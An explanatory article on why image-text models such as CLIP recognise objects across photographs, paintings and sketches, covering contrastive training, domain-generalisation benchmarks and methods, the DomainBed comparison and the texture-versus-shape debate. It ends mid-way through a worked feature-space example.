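# Why vision-language models recognise the same object in photographs, paintings and sketches, and the limits of domain generalisation

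## How image-text models recognise objects, and what a domain is

Image-text models are neural networks that measure how well a picture and a piece of writing fit together. The best known is CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. The name is also used for later models trained the same way, such as the open-source OpenCLIP family. Such a model can label images. If it is given a photograph, an oil painting and a pencil sketch of a dog, along with a list of possible labels, it will usually rank "dog" first for all three. OpenAI did not train CLIP to label dogs, or to match drawings with photographs.

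The result needs explaining because the three images have very little in common as arrays of pixels. The photograph has fur, shadows and a lawn behind the dog. The sketch is a few dozen grey lines on white paper. The previous generation of classifiers, trained on labelled photographs, got most sketches wrong. CLIP may have learned features of dogs that carry over to styles absent from its training, an ability researchers call domain generalisation. Or its training images may have included plenty of sketched dogs, so that a sketch is not a new style to it. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know how the model gets from an image to a label, and what would count as a new style.

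### Two encoders and one space

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns an image into a vector, a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. These vectors are called embeddings, and the space they lie in is the feature space. In ViT-B/16, a standard version of CLIP, the image encoder has 86 million parameters and the text encoder has 63 million, according to *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero, 2026). In the paper's experiments, both encoders output vectors of 512 numbers. The image encoder cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Char and colleagues still describe CLIP as a standard building block, used in image generation, video understanding and chatbots that accept pictures.

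Because both kinds of vector have the same length, one can compare an image directly with a text. The measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between an image vector $u$ and a text vector $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect it, so implementations scale every embedding to length 1 and then take the dot product.

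### The contrastive loss

Two untrained encoders would place images and texts at random. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained both encoders together on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text, and went through the collection 32 times. At every step the model is given a batch of pairs and has to match each image to its text. The batches are very large, and OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, describes the task as predicting which of 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets came with a given image.

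The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_j\cdot v_i/\tau)}\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs in the batch. The embedding of the $i$-th image is $u_i$ and the embedding of its own text is $v_i$, both scaled to length 1. The similarity between image $i$ and text $j$ is $u_i\cdot v_j$, where $j$ runs over the whole batch, and $\tau$ (tau) is the temperature. The first logarithm scores the choice of a text for each image, the second scores the choice of an image for each text, and the loss averages the two. A model that gave every pair the same similarity would have a loss of $\log N$, about 10.4 for a batch of 32,768. To get below that, the encoders have to move each image towards its own text and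 away from the other 32,767 texts.

The temperature $\tau$ sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. Cosine similarities between images and texts tend to fall in a narrow band, and dividing by a small $\tau$ widens it. Radford and colleagues trained $\tau$ along with the model's other parameters, starting it at 0.07 and preventing it from falling below 0.01.

The formula has no term for object classes or style, so everything a CLIP model learns about dogs or sketches comes from which texts accompanied which images.

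### Labelling without training on the task

To turn a trained CLIP model into a classifier, one writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and runs these through the text encoder. The label of an image is the class whose text embedding is most similar to the image embedding. This is zero-shot classification: the user supplies the names of the classes and no example images. Where a probability is wanted, the usual formula, which *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) sets out among others, has the same shape as one half of the loss:

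$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(u\cdot w_c/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(u\cdot w_k/\tau)}$$

where $u$ is the embedding of image $x$, $w_c$ is the text embedding for class $c$, and $k$ runs over all the classes on offer.

As an invented example, suppose the temperature $\tau$ is 0.01 and the only classes are dog and cat. A photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.28 with the dog text and 0.22 with the cat text. Dividing by 0.01 gives 28 and 22, so the probability of "dog" is $1/(1+e^{-6})$, about 0.998. A sketch of a dog has similarities of 0.25 and 0.22, so its probability is $1/(1+e^{-3})$, about 0.95. The sketch is less similar to the dog text than the photograph is, and its lead over "cat" is half as large, but it gets the same label with apparently high confidence. Much of that confidence comes from the temperature. At 0.07, the same similarities would give probabilities of 0.70 for the photograph and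 0.61 for the sketch, and "dog" would still rank above "cat" for both.

The model's probabilities depend only on the differences between similarities. A painting that scores 0.21 for "dog" and 0.15 for "cat" is the furthest of the three images from the dog caption, but it still gets a probability of 0.998 for "dog", the same as the photograph, because the gap is again 0.06. A style can therefore move an image far from every caption without changing its label, so identical labels are weak evidence that a photograph and a sketch are close together in feature space.

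A smaller lead makes errors more likely when the list of classes includes similar ones. If the list also includes "wolf", and "wolf" scores 0.245 for the sketch, the probability of "dog" drops from 0.95 to about 0.60, and one slightly odd pencil line could change the answer. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that most tests in this field are based on, has 1,000 classes, more than a hundred of which are dog breeds. A model can score almost perfectly when it has to distinguish seven kinds of sketched object and do much worse with a thousand.

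The wording of the text also affects accuracy. Researchers commonly write several sentences per class from templates and average their embeddings, as Char and colleagues do. Some fit the sentence to the style of the test images. For sketches, *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) uses "This is a sketch of a" followed by the class name, and for mixed artwork a sentence that begins "This is an artistic rendering of". This wording gives the text encoder the style of the images but doesn't reveal the right class, because it is the same for every class. Two published accuracies on the same images may differ only because the wording did.

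### Where one domain stops and the next begins

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) defines a domain as a group of images that share a style, such as natural images, sketches or paintings. In many datasets, the word has a looser meaning that also covers images from a shared source. For example, product photographs from shopping sites may form one domain and snapshots of the same objects another.

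No measurement settles where one domain ends and another begins. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) makes the most careful attempt to draw a border, sorting millions of web images by texture. It labels an image natural if it preserves fine-grained texture, which includes photographs with light filters and high-quality computer renders. It labels an image a rendition if its textures are flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and graphics. Images with elements of both or of neither are labelled ambiguous.

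The rule ignores how an image was made, so a photorealistic painting would count as natural, and a real photograph can count as a rendition if blur or heavy editing has destroyed enough of its texture. Collages are ambiguous, as are tattoos when much of the hand or back is visible, and sculptures with real objects around them. A shoe with a familiar logo counts as natural, but a photograph of an object with a distinct drawn logo is ambiguous. A stylised picture lying on a bedsheet counts as a rendition, even with the bedsheet visible.

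People disagree about which domain an image belongs to, even when they have a written handbook. One annotator labelled 19,000 images at a rate of 750 to 1,000 an hour. Two more then reviewed 3,000 of them, and the majority verdict matched the original label for 93%. For the rest, about one image in fourteen, the domain depended on who labelled it. This level of agreement is good enough for sorting out clear cases, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues kept only images on which their automatic classifiers were very confident.

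How images are divided into domains also changes what a test result means. Some benchmarks treat cartoons and paintings as separate domains, so testing a model trained on paintings with a cartoon measures generalisation to an unseen domain. If the only domains are natural images and renditions, the model has already trained on the cartoon's domain.

### The benchmark datasets

Five image collections come up often. PACS, from 2017, is named after its four domains: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. It is small, with 9,991 images in seven classes such as dog, guitar and house. Office-Home, from the same year, has about 15,500 images of 65 everyday objects in the domains art, clipart, product and real world. The product and real-world images are all photographs, and differ mainly in source and background.

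DomainNet, from 2019, is far larger, with close to 600,000 images in 345 classes. Its six domains are real (mostly photographs), painting, clipart, infograph, sketch and quickdraw (rough doodles from an online drawing game). The remaining two sets use ImageNet classes, so researchers can test an ImageNet classifier on them without retraining it. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,889 black-and-white sketches covering all 1,000 classes. ImageNet-R (the R is for renditions) has 30,000 images from 200 of the classes, including paintings, embroidery and toys. A photograph of a plush toy has real texture, so ImageNet-R's definition of a rendition is broader than the texture rule's.

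Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked how pure these sets are by labelling 1,000 images from each part of DomainNet and from the ImageNet test sets.

| Test set | Natural | Rendition | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 934 | 16 | 50 |
| DomainNet real | 836 | 111 | 53 |
| ImageNet-R | 22 | 859 | 119 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 49 | 937 | 14 |
| DomainNet painting | 101 | 795 | 104 |
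| DomainNet clipart | 48 | 933 | 19 |
| DomainNet infograph | 134 | 720 | 146 |
| DomainNet sketch | 24 | 942 | 34 |
| DomainNet quickdraw | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

Of DomainNet's domains, only the doodles contain a single kind of image. A model that could recognise only photographs might still score about 10% on the paintings, because about a tenth of them count as natural images under the texture rule. Conversely, 111 of the 1,000 "real" images are renditions, so a model trained on that part of DomainNet has had some drawings to learn from.

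### How well CLIP and its successors do

In 2021, Radford and colleagues compared their best CLIP model with ResNet-101, a conventional network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Both models have 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet's own test images, so neither is simply the better classifier of photographs. On ImageNet-R, ResNet-101's accuracy fell to 37.7%, while CLIP's was 88.9%. On ImageNet-Sketch, ResNet-101 scored 25.2% and CLIP scored 60.2%.

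CLIP and ResNet-101 are matched only on ImageNet accuracy. ResNet-101 learned from about 1.3 million images, nearly all photographs, while CLIP learned from 400 million images of many kinds. Radford and colleagues name the large and diverse training set, and the use of captions instead of fixed labels, as possible reasons for CLIP's robustness. The comparison shows that CLIP handles renditions far better than ResNet-101 but does not establish why.

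In a further experiment, they fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's image embeddings, using ImageNet's labelled training photographs. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4% on ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 2.8 points on ImageNet-Sketch. Improving accuracy on ImageNet therefore doesn't guarantee better accuracy on drawings, even when the image encoder stays the same.

Newer encoders have improved on both. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta trained on 5.4 billion image-text pairs and then on 22 million captioned videos. The paper compares it with, among others, the largest model from *SigLIP 2* (2025), a family of multilingual encoders from Google whose training uses a variant of the contrastive loss. The figures below are accuracies in per cent, all zero-shot except those for ResNet-101 and for CLIP with the fitted classifier.

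| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet | 76.2 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| CLIP, best 2021 model | 76.2 | 88.9 | 60.2 |
| The same CLIP with a classifier fitted to ImageNet | 85.4 | 84.2 | 57.4 |
| Perception Encoder, smallest | 78.4 | 88.7 | 66.1 |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 85.4 | 96.5 | 76.5 |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 85.0 | 96.6 | 77.4 |

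The models in the third and fifth rows have the same ImageNet accuracy but differ by 12 points on ImageNet-R and 19 on ImageNet-Sketch. The smallest Perception Encoder, whose image encoder has only about 90 million parameters, roughly equals the best CLIP model of 2021 on ImageNet-R and beats it on ImageNet-Sketch. Bolya and colleagues present their largest model as the strongest overall. It averages 86.6 on six ImageNet-style tests, compared with 86.2 for SigLIP 2, but SigLIP 2 is slightly ahead on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

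Changes to the training recipe can also produce gains without more data. Bolya and colleagues kept the training set at 2.3 billion images and changed the recipe one step at a time. Several steps raised the average over the six tests more than they raised ImageNet accuracy. For example, adding a final stage with larger images raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.5 points and the average by 1.4. That average combines sketches and artwork with photographs of objects at odd angles, so it doesn't measure the effect of style separately.

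ImageNet-R has 200 classes to choose from, while ImageNet has 1,000, with many more similar classes among them, so the 96% on ImageNet-R does not mean that artwork is now easier than photographs. ImageNet-Sketch uses all 1,000 classes, which makes it fairer to compare with ImageNet. On that comparison, the gap between photographs and drawings has shrunk from 16 points for the 2021 CLIP to between 7 and 9 for the two newest models. Some of the remaining gap may never close, because black-and-white drawings leave out colour, and certain pairs of birds or dog breeds differ mainly in colour.

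## Domain generalisation before web-scale pre-training

Before CLIP, researchers trained image classifiers on thousands of labelled images, or at most a few million, from a handful of known sources. A style could be almost entirely absent from training, so work from this period shows fairly clearly how networks handle a new one. Researchers put much of their effort into learning invariant features, meaning features that are the same for a photograph and a sketch of the same object. By 2020 there was little evidence that this worked better than ordinary training.

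### The formal problem

Blanchard, Lee and Scott formalised the problem in 2011 in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*. Their application was blood analysis. A laboratory has cell measurements from past patients, and an expert has marked which cells are lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. The laboratory wants to label a new patient's cells automatically. Each patient is treated as a separate domain because measurements vary between patients for biological and technical reasons.

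In symbols, a domain is a probability distribution over pairs of an input $X$ and a label $Y$. The training domains $P_1,\dots,P_N$ are independent draws from $\mu$, a distribution over possible domains, and the test domain $P_T$ is one more draw. The aim is to find a predictor $f$, using labelled examples from the training domains, that has the lowest expected loss $\ell$ on a new domain:

$$\mathcal{E}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{P_T\sim\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_T}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

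The training and test domains are related only because both are drawn from $\mu$. A new patient is plausibly another draw from the population that supplied the earlier ones, but it is much less clear what population photographs, paintings and cartoons come from, or whether sketches belong to it. There are also very few domains to learn from. The error margin in Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of training domains, even with unlimited data per domain. A test on PACS holds out one of its four domains, which leaves $N=3$.

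In *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013) proposed the strategy that many later methods follow. They looked for a transformation of the data that makes the training domains resemble each other while preserving what predicts the label, then applied it to new domains without retraining. They assumed that the probability of a label given an input is the same in every domain, or changes smoothly with the distribution of inputs.

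Domain adaptation is easier than domain generalisation because the learner may use unlabelled data from the target domain during training. If the target is sketches, it can train on unlabelled sketches, which a domain generalisation method would not have. Blanchard and colleagues' predictor receives the new patient's whole unlabelled sample at test time and can adjust to it. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) places this approach between adaptation and generalisation, along with methods that update a trained model on unlabelled test images. A model trained on captioned sketches has had more help than any of these settings allows.

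### A bound on the target error

The usual justification for invariant features comes from the theory of adaptation. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered two classes, one source domain $S$ and one target domain $T$. They proved that every classifier $h$ in a chosen family $\mathcal H$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T)+\lambda$$

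plus a sampling term, omitted here, that shrinks as the number of images grows.

The target error $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the share of target images that $h$ gets wrong, and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the same share for the source. The divergence $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often a pair disagrees on source images and how often it disagrees on target images. If two classifiers agree on nearly all photographs but disagree on half the sketches, labelled photographs give almost no help in choosing between them. The term $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the family achieves. When it is large, no classifier in the family works well in both domains.

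In an invented example, a classifier with 3% error on photographs, a divergence of 0.4 and a $\lambda$ of 0.05 has at most 28% error on sketches, though the true error may be far lower. At the maximum divergence of 2, the bound exceeds 100% and so gives no information about the error.

Ben-David and colleagues also showed how to estimate a divergence of this kind without target labels, by training a classifier to tell source images from target images. The estimate is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it separates them perfectly. Photographs and pencil sketches are so easy to tell apart that the bound is useless for raw images. Features that hide the domain are therefore appealing, because they reduce the divergence while training on labelled source images keeps the source error low.

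But $\lambda$ also depends on the features, and measuring it requires target labels. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each input is a single number instead of an image. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 have label 1. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 have label 1. All other inputs have label 0. A classifier that predicts 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no mistakes in either domain, so $\lambda=0$.

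We can align the two domains by adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input. Both then fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, and the divergence is exactly zero. But 0.8 came from −0.2 in the source, where the label is 1, and from 1.8 in the target, where the label is 0. The source and target labels disagree like this at every value, so any classifier's source error and target error add up to 1. Alignment has raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the source misclassifies the entire target. The equivalent for images would be features that place sketched cats on top of photographed dogs, which an alignment penalty can't distinguish from the correct arrangement.

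*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives another example, in which a feature that seems harmless can have the same effect. Source points fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters of a square, and target points fill the other two quarters. A point's true label is whether it lies in the left or right half. In the source, the points on the left are exactly those in the upper half, so height predicts the label as well as horizontal position does. Each coordinate alone also has the same distribution in both domains. A learner that keeps only height therefore aligns the domains perfectly and makes no errors on the source, but it mislabels every target point. Photographs pose a milder version of this problem, because a dog's fur and outline appear together and a network can classify the training images by either.

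### Four ways to enforce invariance

The methods below all train a featuriser $\phi$, which turns images into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns features into labels. Training minimises the classification error over all source domains plus a weighted penalty for differences between those domains. In domain generalisation, the penalty covers only the source domains. It can align the features of photographs, paintings and cartoons, but if sketches are held out of training, it doesn't ensure that their features will align with the rest.

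**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** compares whole distributions of features. At each training step, the program takes a batch from every source domain, computes the features and applies a kernel $k$, a function that scores the similarity of two vectors. A common choice is $k(a,b)=\exp(-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. For domains $P$ and $Q$,

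$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}\,k(a,a')+\mathbb{E}\,k(b,b')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b)$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are features of independent images from $P$, and $b$ and $b'$ are features of independent images from $Q$. This is the average similarity within each domain minus twice the average similarity between them. If every photograph sat at one point and every sketch at another, a distance $\sigma$ away, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ would be 0.79. At a tenth of that distance it would be 0.01. With this kernel it reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. Muandet and colleagues penalise a version for any number of domains: the average squared distance of each domain's mean, in the space the kernel defines, from the mean of all of them. Methods for making a model forget a style maximise a discrepancy of this kind instead.

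Using MMD to match feature distributions is a mistake when class proportions differ between domains. Suppose half the photographs show dogs and half show cats, but 90% of the sketches show dogs. An appendix to *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) points out that identical feature distributions force a classifier to predict each label at the same rate in both domains. A classifier that is perfect on the photographs will therefore label half the sketches as dogs, and so mislabel at least 40% of the sketches. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proves a more general but looser bound. If the features are fully invariant and the source error is zero, the target error is at least half the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between the two domains' class proportions.

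**CORAL** matches only the mean and covariance of the features. With $m$ for a domain's mean feature vector and $C$ for its covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together, the penalty has the form

$$\lVert m_P-m_Q\rVert^2+\lVert C_P-C_Q\rVert_F^2$$

where the subscript $F$ means that one squares and sums the entries of the matrix. This is cheap to compute, but it assumes that means and covariances capture the differences that matter. A domain whose features form two tight clusters at −1 and 1 has the same mean and variance as one whose features form a single bell curve around 0, and CORAL treats them as aligned. Uneven classes cause trouble here too. If dogs sit at 1 and cats at −1, the mean is 0 for the photographs above and 0.8 for the sketches, and the penalty pushes against a correct arrangement.

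**Domain-adversarial training (DANN)** adds a discriminator, a second network that predicts an image's domain from its features. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer errors and the featuriser to make the discriminator err more, while also reducing classification error so that the features stay useful. Training the featuriser this way tries to reduce the divergence between domains as Ben-David and colleagues estimate it, which is zero when the discriminator does no better than chance.

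With the dogs and cats above, though, the discriminator can beat chance by predicting "sketch" whenever the features indicate a dog. The featuriser can prevent this only by making the features of dogs and cats more alike. A variant called C-DANN therefore matches features across domains separately for each class. This is possible because every source domain in domain generalisation has class labels, whereas the target domain in adaptation has none.

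**Invariant risk minimisation (IRM)** drops the demand for matching distributions. It looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every source domain:

$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\sum_{d}R_d(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_d(\bar w\circ\phi)\ \text{ for every } d$$

where $R_d$ is the classification loss in source domain $d$. Practical versions replace the constraint with a penalty. Suppose a grassy background indicates a dog 90% of the time in one domain and 70% of the time in another. The best use of the background then differs between the two, and the constraint excludes it. An outline that is equally informative in both passes. Class proportions may differ as long as the best classifier stays the same. IRM does assume, however, that misleading features vary among the source domains. If fur texture predicts "dog" equally well in photographs and detailed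 paintings, it passes the test, and the classifier is still stuck when it meets a pencil sketch with no fur.

### DomainBed

By 2020 there were dozens of such methods, but researchers had tested them with different networks, datasets and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms under equal conditions using DomainBed, software released with the paper. The baseline was empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training that minimises the average error over the pooled source domains, with no added penalty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had also co-written *Invariant Risk Minimization*, so the comparison included one of their own methods.

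For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested algorithms on seven datasets: PACS, Office-Home, DomainNet, a set of photographs from several older collections, a set of wildlife camera images, and two sets of handwritten digits with artificial rotations or colours. Each domain in turn served as the test domain. For the photographs and artwork, they fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network pre-trained on ImageNet, and varied the training images with random crops, flips and colour changes. They tried 20 random settings of the hyperparameters for each algorithm. Hyperparameters are quantities set before training, such as learning rate and penalty weight. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

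Choosing among the 20 settings is awkward, because images from the test domain are supposed to be unavailable. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method without a rule for this choice is incomplete, and compared three rules:

- **Training-domain validation** sets aside a fifth of each source domain, pools those images and picks the setting with the best accuracy on them.
- **Leave-one-domain-out** trains several models, each missing a different source domain, and picks the setting with the best average accuracy on the missing domains. It then retrains on all the source domains.
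- **Oracle selection** uses images from the test domain. The study allowed one query per setting and no early stopping, and did not count this as a valid way to benchmark.

The table gives accuracies in per cent for ERM and the invariance methods. The results for individual datasets use training-domain validation, and the last three columns give the average over all seven datasets under each model-selection rule.

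| Algorithm | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet | Average, training-domain | Average, leave-one-out | Average, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.7 | 67.5 | 41.2 | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| MMD | 85.0 | 67.7 | 39.4 | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| CORAL | 86.0 | 68.6 | 41.8 | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| DANN | 84.6 | 65.4 | 38.4 | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| C-DANN | 82.8 | 65.6 | 38.9 | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
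| IRM | 84.4 | 66.6 | 35.7 | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |

No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than a point under any rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM with the best published results on four datasets, and ERM was better on all four. On PACS, for instance, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. They credit the larger network, the image variations and careful tuning, and note that rival methods might also gain from these. Matching the domains within each class should have helped with uneven classes, but it did no better than plain DANN under the two legitimate rules.

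The results on the coloured digits partly explain the disappointment. Colour predicts the label in that dataset, but the relationship changes between domains, which is the situation IRM was designed for. With oracle selection, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM scored 58.5%. With training-domain validation, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM scored 52.0%. IRM had a good setting, but it couldn't be found using accuracy on the training domains, presumably because a model that exploits colour does better on those domains.

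Blanchard and colleagues had reported a similar result in 2011. They trained on ten patients, tested on 25 others, and compared their method with pooling the ten patients' data. Their method mislabelled 2.29% of cells, and pooling 2.32%.

Networks still generalised to unseen domains. On PACS, which has seven classes, ERM classified 79.1% of sketches correctly after fine-tuning on photographs, paintings and cartoons. The cartoons presumably helped, since they and sketches are both drawings. ERM scored 78.0% on cartoons, 88.1% on paintings and 97.8% on photographs when each was the unseen domain. On Office-Home, which has 65 classes, accuracy on unseen clipart was only 53.4%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz questioned whether anyone should expect a network trained only on realistic photographs to classify cartoons, and observed that a user who needed a cartoon classifier could just label a few cartoons.

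### What later work says of the finding

One possible reason for the weak results is that the penalties interfere with learning the task. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that minimising the training error and a penalty together can leave the training error higher than necessary, which reduces accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar domains. It proposes minimising the penalty only among solutions that already minimise the training error, and its experiments support this explanation. The invariance penalties may therefore have been useful, but joint training may have prevented models from benefiting from them.

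The largest recent test covers video, sound, text and machine vibrations rather than still pictures. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (May 2026), Dong, Li and colleagues trained 7,402 networks on six datasets, using ERM and eight specialised methods, with training-domain validation throughout. They conclude that the specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ERM.

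Their own figures vary more than that. In sentiment analysis, the best method beats ERM by one point, 66.6% to 65.6%. The lead is five points in recognising kitchen activities from video and sound, and eight in diagnosing motor faults, 78.2% to 69.9%. But the method that leads on kitchen video and sound comes last on motor faults, below ERM. Someone with a new problem and no test data would not know which method to pick, and to that extent the 2020 finding still stands.

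One of these datasets involves a change of style, showing people, animals and cartoon characters performing the same seven actions. Trained on video and sound from the people and animals, ERM recognised 53.4% of the cartoon actions and the best specialised method 55.8%. A model trained on the cartoons themselves reached 88.5%, so using data from the target style improved accuracy by some 33 points, compared with about two from the choice of algorithm.

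Newer methods that fine-tune CLIP have dramatically raised scores on the image benchmarks. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, however, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) question how much of the gain is due to the methods.

### Texture and shape

The usual explanation for why photo-trained networks fail on sketches is that they recognise objects by surface texture, which sketches lack. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first tested this directly by showing people and convolutional networks (CNNs) silhouettes and edge drawings of objects from 16 classes. The networks did much worse than the people, especially on the edge drawings. But the networks had not been trained on such images, which alone could explain the result.

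A style-transfer program repainted one object with the texture of another to create images with conflicting shape and texture cues, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, shape accounted for 95.9% of people's answers and 22.1% of ResNet-50's. For three other networks, the share ranged from 17% to 43%.

Geirhos and colleagues traced the preference for texture to the training data. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right ImageNet class among its top five guesses 70% of the time, so training on ImageNet does little to make a network learn outlines. They then repainted every ImageNet image in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose shape 81% of the time. Its top-five accuracy on ordinary photographs was 82.6%, although it had not trained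 on any. A ResNet-50 trained on photographs had a top-five accuracy of only 16.4% on the repainted images.

Several studies have since criticised the conflict test. The program spreads the texture across the background as well as the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the background consistently raised shape scores across 86 networks.

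Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that people in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time. When they smoothed out the texture, ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy and people kept 98%. When they cut the images into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape, ResNet-50 kept 28% and people kept 76%. The researchers conclude that ImageNet-trained CNNs rely mainly on local shape.

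The 80% probably understates the role of texture. The paper found that a nearly identical smoothing filter leaves about half of the texture in place, and most of the test images were ones that ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the highest confidence. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces. Still, a network that relied only on texture should not have lost 72% of its accuracy when the texture inside each piece was intact.

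Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to how cue-conflict tests are scored. A model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The images are also poor, because the 88 participants in their study often disagreed about which texture a conflict image contained. With new images that isolate either shape or texture, and a score that uses the full list of classes, ResNet-50's measured preference for texture fell from 0.77 to 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference.

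A strong, general texture bias therefore looks doubtful, and we have a weaker explanation for why photo-trained networks fail on sketches than we seemed to have in 2018. Sketches preserve many local contours, so a network that relied on local shape should handle them better than these networks do. Perhaps pencil lines differ too much from the edges in photographs. The networks would then be failing simply because sketches are unfamiliar, an explanation that Geirhos and colleagues had tried to rule out.

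The evidence that training matters has held up better. In Burgert and colleagues' shuffling test, ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy, but 62% when trained with a modern recipe. A CLIP model kept 76%, the same as people, while a transformer of the same size without caption training kept 64%. Size can't explain that gap, but either the training images or the captions could, as with CLIP's lead over ResNet-101.

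## What "close together in feature space" means, and what has been measured

Before CLIP, researchers added penalties to the loss so that a photograph and a sketch of the same object would produce the same features. CLIP's loss has no such penalty, but papers often describe its feature space as if CLIP had been trained with one. In *Approximate Domain Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Kawamura, Goto and colleagues (2025) call the domains in that space highly entangled. They reason that a model which recognises objects in every style must have overlapping features for different styles, which makes it hard to change how the model handles one style alone.

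That reasoning skips a step, because several quite different arrangements of a feature space would let a model recognise sketched dogs. "Entangled" can mean at least three things:

- **Mixed neighbours:** an image's nearest neighbours show the same object in other styles. A sketched dog is nearer to a photographed dog than a photographed cat is.
- **Unreadable domain:** nothing in the embedding reveals whether the image is a photograph or a sketch. Even a classifier trained for the purpose does no better than chance.
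- **Shared class directions:** the direction that leads from cats to dogs is the same among sketches as among photographs.

A feature space can have some of these properties and lack the others, so it matters which one a given measurement tests.

### An example with four images

Suppose an encoder turns each image into two numbers. It places a dog photo at (1, 0.3), a dog sketch at (1, −0.3), a cat photo at (−1, 0.3) and a cat sketch at (−1, −0.3).

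The dog photo is 0.6 away from the dog sketch, 2 away from the cat photo and $\sqrt{2^2+0.6^2}\approx 2.09$ away from the cat sketch. Its nearest neighbour is therefore the same animal in the other style, as it is for the other three images. Cosine similarity gives the same ranking: 0.83 for the dog sketch, −0.83 for the cat photo and −1 for the cat sketch. The step from cat to dog is (2, 0) in both photos and sketches, so the two domains share a class direction. The domain can still be identified perfectly from the second number, which is positive for every photo and negative for every sketch.

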